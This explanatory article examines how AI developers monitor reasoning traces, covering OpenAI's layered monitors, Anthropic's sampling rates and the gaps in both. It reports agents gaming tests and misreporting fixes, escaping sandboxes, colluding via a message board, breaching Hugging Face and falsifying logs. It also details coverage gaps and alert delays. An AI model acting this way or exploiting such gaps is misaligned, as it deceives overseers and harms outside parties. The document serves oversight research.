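# Do companies that run AI systems read their reasoning, and what makes them look or not look?

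## What is a reasoning trace, and who could read it?

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI language model writes for itself before and between its answers or actions. Researchers also call it the model's chain of thought. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work this way, and the other large developers' leading models now do the same. Most of the text is in ordinary language, so a company that runs such a model could read it for signs of error, deception or rule-breaking.

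A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model first writes working notes, in which it may restate the problem, try an approach, give it up and check a sum. It then writes an answer that builds on those notes. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, the notes run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and recent models also write them between tool uses. In the guide's sample usage record, the customer pays for all 1,186 output tokens but doesn't see the 1,024 that were reasoning.

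An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a browser or a command line. The transcript of its session consists of the instructions it received, its reasoning trace, a log of its actions and their results, and its final answer.

### A failing test

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates invoices and to make sure that all twelve of the program's automatic tests pass. Eleven already do. The twelfth expects a total of £10.05, but the program returns £10.04.

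The agent reads the code and writes in its trace that the rounding fault is in a module that many other programs share, and that rewriting the module would take a long time. It adds that the task only asks for passing tests, and that the quickest option is to change the expected figure in the test to £10.04. The only notable entry in the action log is then an edit to test_invoices.py, followed by a run in which twelve tests pass. In its answer, the agent says it has fixed the rounding problem and that all tests now pass.

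The part about the tests is true, but the part about the rounding problem is false. Someone who sees only the answer has no reason to doubt either part. Someone who has the log can see that a test file was edited, but honest repairs often involve such edits too, because programmers update outdated tests. To find the fault from the log, a reviewer would have to read the edit and know the correct invoice total. The trace gives the reason for the edit in plain words.

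OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes real agents that, during training, wrote in their traces that they planned to cheat. They received partly written code and an instruction to make all its tests pass. One wrote that it could define a function that always skips, which "should skip all tests", and then added the function. Others announced their plan with the words "Let's hack".

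### Why researchers want to read traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), argues that the readable trace is a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Later work on the subject often returns to this argument. Forty-one people signed the paper in July 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who wrote for themselves and not for their employers.

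Part of their argument is about training. Users could get older models to reason step by step by asking, but training had pushed that text, like everything else the model wrote, to look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final result and don't grade the trace. A trace can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

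Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, which produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Information only moves up the stack, so to use a late result in a further step, the model has to write it out as text and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace at some point. They think many of the most serious harms, such as undetected sabotage, would likely take planning of that length.

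They distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so. A model may write down its plan for an easy task without needing to, and a monitor can use that plan, but the model could lose the habit. The invoice case looks like propensity, because a capable model could probably change one figure in one file without any notes. So the argument gives weaker assurance for the kind of petty cheating that traces have exposed so far than for tasks that require thinking out loud.

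Korbak and colleagues named several ways developers could lose the readable trace. Heavier training on results alone may let traces drift away from legible English. Grading traces directly may teach a model to write acceptable ones, and training on the answers may also affect the traces. New designs may let a model take more reasoning steps internally. Developers' own measurements have since shown some loss. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though it still found the traces legible. Press reports have linked Astra's decline to a design that does more of its reasoning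 internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

### What a trace can leave out

Even a legible trace is text the model produces on the way to an answer, not a record of the computation behind that answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways the trace can differ from the computation.

The model may have settled on its answer immediately and then written a justification. In the invoice case, the agent could settle on editing the test as soon as it sees the failure, then write that the expected figure looks out of date. A reader would take this for a correction made in good faith. Or the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words do not reflect what it computes. The remaining possibility is steganography, in which the choice or order of words carries information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

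Researchers have indirect tests for both after-the-fact justification and encoded reasoning. They insert mistakes into a trace or cut it short and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on the trace. They also paraphrase the trace, since rewording should destroy a hidden code. A 2025 explainer, *A step by step introduction to chain of thought monitorability*, reports that studies to that date had frequently found after-the-fact justification, but had found encoded reasoning mainly in experiments designed to produce it.

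A reasoning trace may give a reader little evidence of cheating, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. The company had trained an agent with a penalty for traces that revealed cheating. The agent began its notes with "Nothing problematic here", considered several repairs to the code, and mentioned in half a line that the test might be adapted to the program's behaviour. It then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing.

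A more basic difficulty is that some traces may be hard to understand. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI, in a report on misaligned activity by its agents, printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the traces, presumably because outsiders could not have followed the originals.

Traces can still be useful for oversight. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence about whether a trace reflects the model's computation (its faithfulness) does not settle whether it helps a monitor detect misbehaviour, or the reverse. If the invoice agent's trace mentions changing the expected figure, that is enough to catch it, even if the trace is incomplete. A trace that shows no misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that there was none. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does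 not require thinking out loud, a misaligned model's notes can look benign, and that monitoring them could create a false sense of safety.

### Who receives what

Li and colleagues also rank the material available to an overseer by its distance from the computation. The model's internal activity comes first, then the raw trace as the model wrote it, then a processed version such as a summary, and last the explanation that a user sees. Each step can lose information. They argue that a summary may drop the hesitations and reversals that a monitor would need, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but their experiments did not cover summaries. In the invoice case, a summary might read "investigated a rounding discrepancy and updated the tests", which would be accurate but would not help a monitor.

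When the developer, the company that trained the model, runs the model on its own machines, it has the raw trace for as long as it keeps the text.

A cloud host also has the raw trace if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. If the model is closed, what the host can see depends on its arrangement with the developer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the company's open-weight models, says that whoever implements them can access the raw trace for analysis and safety research. It also tells implementers not to show the trace to end users, because the trace may contain harmful material or reveal the implementer's instructions to the model.

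A business that builds its product on another company's model normally receives the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. OpenAI, at least, also provides a summary of the reasoning on request. A customer that has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data can get the reasoning in encrypted form, to send back with the next request. Vercel, an intermediary that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that a request for reasoning may return no visible text, and that leaving the reasoning out of the response does not stop the model from reasoning.

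The end user sees what the product displays, which for OpenAI's closed models is a summary at most.

An outside evaluator gets the same access as any customer unless the developer agrees to give more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, got more access for its pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers shared internal models and, as Davies and Bearman note, their raw traces, under agreed terms.

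### What "monitoring" can mean

A company that says it monitors its models may be doing any of four things, which differ greatly in what they would catch.

A company may simply store the transcripts, which makes it possible to read them later but does not by itself detect anything. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. It found them by scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and one case from January was not found until August.

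A company may scan the traces with ordinary software, for instance by searching for suspicious phrases or forbidden commands. This is cheap to run, but it finds only the words it is given. A search for "hack" would find some of the agents in OpenAI's training runs but miss the invoice agent, which never used the word.

A company may have a model judge the transcripts. In the research literature, "monitor" usually means a program, most often another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones. Some monitors read only the actions, while others also read the trace. OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents was GPT-4o, an existing model, with a simple prompt. In an experiment in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one model worked on an assigned task while a second reviewed its actions and flagged any sign that the first was also pursuing another task.

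A model can also misjudge in ways that an expert would not. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a security analysis that claimed certain characters in a text would make a program overrun its memory. All three models accepted the claim, even though they had been given the code and the correct answer. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same character, so the overrun could not happen.

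A person may also read the transcripts. People can follow up a doubt and ask what the invoice should have come to, but there are far too few of them to read every trace. A trace of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 English words, which takes about an hour to read. People therefore tend to read last, and only the few transcripts that software or a model has flagged.

That arrangement works only if the earlier stages run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic itself reported. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate Anthropic's models. The logging that would have passed flagged exchanges to a reviewer did not run either, although the raw transcripts existed throughout.

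For this reason, a monitor's accuracy means little without its coverage, the share of a system's activity that it examines. If a monitor reads a tenth of the traffic and flags nine in ten of the violations it reads, it flags nine in a hundred of all violations, assuming they are spread evenly. Davies and Bearman leave coverage out of the indicators they want developers to publish, though they mention that red-team exercises have found weaknesses in coverage.

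The invoice agent writes its plan before it touches the file, so a monitor that reads the trace as it appears could hold back the edit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that the main attraction of traces is the chance to spot harmful intent or flawed reasoning before an action. When the monitor flags a step, the system can block it, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review. However, the agent has to wait for a verdict, and every false positive (a harmless case that the monitor flags) interrupts somebody's work. Korbak and colleagues think even a high rate of false positives is tolerable when the model can easily try again.

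A monitor that runs overnight has time to read the whole session. It would find the same sentence about the expected figure, but perhaps after the company had put the program into use and sent out the invoices. The company could easily restore an edited test the next morning, but not a deleted database that had no backup.

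## What do AI developers say they inspect inside their own companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to read the work of agents inside their own companies, mostly after the agents have acted. OpenAI says it reviews all of the work in the categories that worry it most, and an alert about some of it can reach a person within minutes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was reading samples of most kinds of internal traffic, and it has since extended its coverage.

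AI developers often use agents internally that are newer than anything they sell, and these agents can have wide access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can connect an internally deployed model to the open internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in stages. In August 2026, it described classifiers that picked out suspicious activity and passed it to automated investigators. It aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of detection at that time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it had introduced "universal monitoring of full trajectories, including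 chains of thought" for GPT-6 Astra. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps.

OpenAI then described the whole system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, while the later ones use more on the cases that remain. The layers screen for behaviour such as deception, unauthorised action and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

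Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally rather than in its text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site, OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms this causes. The company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer.

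That sample gives little protection against a single violation, because one that the probes miss has only a one-in-twenty chance of being passed on. An agent would have to repeat the violation in about 14 separately sampled pieces of activity for there to be an even chance that at least one is passed on. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss.

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. In the invoice example, this model would read the agent's remark that changing the expected figure was the quickest option. It would also read the user's request, so it could check whether the user had allowed such a change.

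On a long task, the reviewer may not see everything the agent did. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent that fills this window summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. A reviewer with the same context would presumably miss whatever the summary left out. The investigating agent in Layer 2 can recover this information by reading the transcripts from before each summary and reconstructing the order of events.

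The investigating agent can also look up what an evaluation was for. This matters because an agent in a security test may have instructions to break into a practice system, while the same commands aimed at a real company would be a serious incident. The investigating agent can also write and run code in an isolated environment. With the invoice agent, it could run the repaired program and find that the program still returns £10.04.

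OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Security investigators look for events that may require someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (a closed environment that isolates it from other systems). Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger. The edited invoice test would probably interest only the alignment investigators.

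In Layer 3, the security investigator compares the transcript with network logs, other system data and information from past incidents. This gives it evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. For example, an agent's trace might describe a harmless test on a local machine while the network log shows a connection to an outside server. The comparison would expose the mismatch unless the agent had also tampered with the log.

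OpenAI applies Layer 3 to internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and to evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for successful attempts. For workloads without Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

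### Which work OpenAI covers, and when it checks

How much OpenAI monitors depends on how capable a model is and what it is doing. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI reports that it also monitors every environment in which those models run with tools. OpenAI monitors most workloads for models it judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic.

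The system therefore seems to cover weaker models only when employees use them through Codex, and OpenAI's "most" means that some work by stronger models is not covered. "All" describes the intended coverage. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested an earlier version and found that it may have missed some of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1, so a model that can read the trace reviews this work even when no probe would have flagged it. The 5% sample matters only for traffic that passes through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes the bypass to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean they raise too many false alarms on this traffic or miss too much of it.

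For the same two kinds of traffic, Layer 1 runs when the agent ends its turn and hands back control, and whenever it summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, which delays the review. If the invoice agent edits the test at 10:05 and then works on other files until noon without summarising, the reviewer would not see the edit until noon. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so the edit would be reviewed by 10:35.

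OpenAI runs the monitors asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for their results and training can continue during an investigation. When a training sample triggers a monitor, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves the reward unchanged. It wants to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, as its earlier penalty on traces did.

### When an alert reaches a person

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is on, meaning that a responder is called straight away instead of being left a report to open. The 15 minutes start with the initial alert, so they don't include any time the activity spent waiting for review. A serious breach on the invoice agent's timetable would already be almost two hours old.

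At OpenAI, only alerts about frontier training can go out at any hour. According to Diario TI, alerts about other traffic go out during working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. The company says false alarms prevent it from running alerts around the clock for every workload.

OpenAI's employees use Codex agents for practical work, often with access to the company's own code. A reviewer model checks this internal use at the end of every turn, and a flagged case can go through both stages of automated investigation. Flagged cases reach people slowly because nobody gets a call when the investigation ends. Staff would have to find the case in the system's reports.

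If the working-hours rule also applies to evaluations, as Diario TI's account implies, an alert at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors, the monitors raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. That could be plenty of time for staff to respond on a Tuesday, but over a weekend they might not see the alert until after the breach, unless the system stopped the agents by itself.

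NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected workload while the investigation continues. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For evaluations, this would probably help more at night than a faster reviewer would.

It is harder to tell how many violations the monitors miss. OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. The post does compare monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol caught significantly more cases than the other two, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for it. All three belong to an older generation than Astra, the model that most needs monitoring.

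### What changed in November and December

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. IT之家 reports that Control Room can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own off switch. Most of the delay now comes before the instruction, while the system waits for a turn to end, reviews it and decides whether to stop the work.

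OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes wider coverage, stating that OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. In October, Diario TI had reported full coverage of tool use for models at least as capable as Astra. How much the November statement adds depends on which models weaker than Astra OpenAI counts as "frontier".

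The November post also says that OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxes and monitors during training because it is less certain then how a model will behave. It gives models in frontier training no live internet access. Employees' agents need more freedom to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It conducts a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

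IT之家 says that this later stage also has real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. "Real-time" could mean that a monitor checks each action before it happens or very soon afterwards. The difference matters for data leaks, because stopping the agent after a leak doesn't recover the data.

OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It has acknowledged that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning traces reveal.

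In December, OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* that it also tracks the monitors' misalignment flags across the steps of a reinforcement learning run, to look for new kinds of behaviour and the return of old ones. The flags help it investigate how training contributes to a problem and decide whether to continue or change the run.

This use of the flags is in some tension with the rule about rewards. OpenAI doesn't penalise a flagged sample, but if researchers repeatedly change or abandon runs that produce many flags, they will tend to keep models that produce few. Some of those models will misbehave less, but others may only reveal less of their misbehaviour. This pressure should be much weaker than a direct penalty, because researchers make decisions about runs far less often than training assigns rewards. It is still a reason to check whether a fall in flags reflects better behaviour.

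The December post also gives a reason to watch models at work as well as test them: a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test required respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The company found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the scores still helped to compare models, but they were less useful for predicting how often any one model would misbehave.

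### Anthropic's sampling

In early 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitoring focused on Claude Code, its coding agent. An Anthropic risk report from that period has sections on offline monitoring of Claude Code, checks on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and what employees happen to notice in ordinary use. Other agent traffic went unmonitored, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings.

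By April, Anthropic was distinguishing asynchronous monitoring, a broader reading of transcripts that finds problems after the fact, from measures that can block an agent's action as it works. The blocking measures included sandboxes, classifiers in internal deployments and AI-assisted review of pull requests.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives sampling rates for that reading. The blog rud.is (2026), which went through the report for its cybersecurity content, lists them as follows.

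| Internal traffic | Monitor and what it reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
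| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Extended thinking is Anthropic's name for its models' reasoning mode. The Opus 4.6 monitor examines all such output from the most common agent software, and presumably reads the reasoning traces. It doesn't see the prompt, so if the invoice agent wrote that it would change the expected figure, the monitor would detect the remark but couldn't determine whether the user had just announced a new rounding rule that made the old figure wrong.

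The Opus 4.8 monitor examines both sides, but for at most a quarter of the calls in any category. About half of the tokens from agent software still reach it at some point, according to rud.is. This is probably because an agent normally sends the model much of the session so far with each new call, so a sampled call includes much of the text from earlier calls that the monitor skipped.

If Anthropic samples each call independently, the monitor has a 58% chance of reading at least one call in a session with three impactful tool calls, and a 94% chance in a session with ten. It could still miss an important action that came after the last sampled call. At the 0.2% rate, the monitor has only about a 2% chance of reviewing any part of a session with ten calls, so a rare problem outside the common coding tools could easily go unread.

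Token coverage is also a poor guide to how soon a monitor sees an action. The monitor may first encounter it in the history attached to a much later call, which it reads offline after the agent has moved on. Half of all tokens is a reasonable amount to read for finding habits that a model repeats, but it gives much less assurance about catching a single theft or deletion.

The monitors are weaker than some of the models they check. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. An older model can usually recognise a plainly written plan to cheat, since spotting an admission is easier than doing the work. It is more likely to miss a subtle flaw that it could not have found on its own, as Li and colleagues' jury of models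 did.

These rates describe a system that Anthropic soon changed. The Risk Report covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi points out. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic uses of its frontier models. This monitoring may still check only a sample of activity, as it did in the Risk Report. Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could still do so then.

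Anthropic made a larger change to training. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. Like OpenAI, it tried to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitoring. It then resumed most reinforcement learning, but kept some high-risk environments on hold until people could review them and others until the classifier was updated.

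### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Google DeepMind has disclosed a prototype monitor that reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems in regular use, which the table compares. Everything except the last row comes from the companies' own statements. The last row covers outside tests, which took place before the expansions of August to November.

| | OpenAI, October to December 2026 | Anthropic, July to August 2026 |
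|---|---|---|
| What the monitors read | Internal activations; conversation, reasoning trace and tool use; for flagged cases, the full history and sometimes network logs | Model outputs, including those with extended thinking; for a sample, the prompts as well |
| What does the reading | Activation probes, a reviewing model and investigating agents | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, plus a classifier in higher-risk training environments |
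| How much they cover | All reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as Astra; all internal Codex traffic; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | About half of agent tokens by the monitor that sees prompts; since August, most other internal agentic use to some degree |
| How soon | At the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises its work, for frontier training and Codex | After the fact, with separate controls that can block some actions |
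| What reaches a person | High-priority alerts, usually within 15 minutes; at any hour for frontier training, in working hours for most other work, and no alerts for Codex | Incidents that need a response; some training environments that need manual review |
| Who has checked | METR and Redwood Research, on the version in use until 21 July | METR, on the coverage in early 2026 |

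## Has that monitoring run when it was needed?

OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the July 2026 evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it learned what the agents had done about a week later. Anthropic did monitor its models, but it read so little of some traffic that it took months to find several unauthorised actions. The clearest success so far was in September, when an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's escape onto the internet within 15 minutes.

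### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In the July evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and has to build a working attack. To prove that the attack works, it has to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store they all shared.

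Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and they rarely gave up. Many looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents in Artifactory, and left messages for them there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

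OpenAI's explanation is that the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR read the traces and came to a somewhat different view. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. OpenAI did have monitors, but they were reading other work.

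On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next day, agents got a Hugging Face production server to return confidential data. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's report treats this attack as separate from the one on Hugging Face. While following up the alert, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and on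 20 July the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the first theft of data from Hugging Face, and might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone. The tool that raised the alert monitors accounts and network activity, not reasoning traces.

OpenAI had monitors that read traces, but it had used them mainly on internal coding and much less on research workloads such as evaluations. Diario TI reports that the company acknowledged in October that its misalignment monitors were not active on the evaluations where the incident began. OpenAI also had an "auto-review" mode in Codex, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. The company later tested this reviewer on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged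 most of the dangerous actions in each run, though it calls these experiments preliminary.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving safeguards off in a test like this, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do and a safeguard that blocks hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But the argument only applies to safeguards that interfere with the agent. A monitor that reads the transcript and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless somebody decides to stop the run.

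### Warnings before the breach

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted in its report that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The message board began in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used a weakness in Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

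On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan for network services that might accept a connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached an outside website by another route. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

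This history makes it less certain that a trace monitor would have prevented the breach. By 27 June responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing, and they let it continue. One possible reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so signs of an attack in its logs look normal. False alarms may also matter. Diario TI (2026), which compares three developers' monitoring, reports that Google DeepMind found most events flagged in its prototype came from misunderstandings or overeager agents rather than hostile intent. Staff who see many such alerts will tend to expect the next one to be harmless too.

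A reasoning trace can help with that judgement because it may show whether an agent knew it was leaving its assigned task. The responders who looked at the port sweep could see what the agents did, but it isn't clear whether they could also see the agents' reasoning.

Nearly everything known about these earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. METR focused its investigation on 7 to 13 July and did not assess how OpenAI handled the incident.

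### What the traces showed afterwards

The agents' reasons were easy to find. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. When one agent found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the scope of their tasks and explained in their reasoning why they would join it anyway. A monitor told to look for unauthorised action would have had a lot to flag.

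The action logs were less dependable. Agents tried to falsify their own records, and METR found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, though it and METR may be describing different records. OpenAI also says the agents were highly explicit about these attempts in their reasoning traces, so in this case someone reading the traces could check the logs against them.

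OpenAI also reviewed the traces of millions of attempts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed and exploited systems outside their task. In the run where OpenAI measured unauthorised communication between agents, the overall rate stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents shouldn't have had, rose sharply.

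Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In another, the agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

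OpenAI had evidence of the relevant habits in its stored traces before the July evaluations began, but a monitor might not have recognised their importance at the time. OpenAI searched the old traces after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it says that hindsight improved its ability to find such cases. Even then, METR had so much text to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

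Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning METR could quote, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claimed in August that the monitoring it had deployed by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In October it reported that, when it replayed the incident, its current monitors raised the alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. As Diario TI points out, this is the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent validation.

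The timeline in OpenAI's August report leaves some doubt about which moment counts as the escape in the replay. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and first ran their own commands on one at 16:07. An alert 30 hours before either event would have come on 9 or 10 July. But agents had already reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July. Either that first contact was not counted as an escape in the replay, or the monitors did not respond to it. An alert on 9 or 10 July would still have been useful, but it would have come about two days after the first sign that the isolation had failed.

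The replay is also an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI expanded its monitors in response to this incident and probably improved them with this kind of behaviour in mind. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' builders had not seen.

A replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert. They had received one on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The replay makes it fairly plausible that OpenAI would have been warned in time, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the warning would have stopped the attack.

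The September incident is better evidence because it happened while the expanded system was running. During a training run, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

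This account also comes from OpenAI, and it covers the part of the company's work that is monitored most closely. The same response would have been less likely for internal Codex traffic, where alerts to people are off. We also can't tell from one caught escape how many others the monitors missed. But this case does show that the July delay was avoidable, since OpenAI went from escape to human review in about 18 minutes when a monitor was running and a person was on call.

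### What Anthropic's sampling missed

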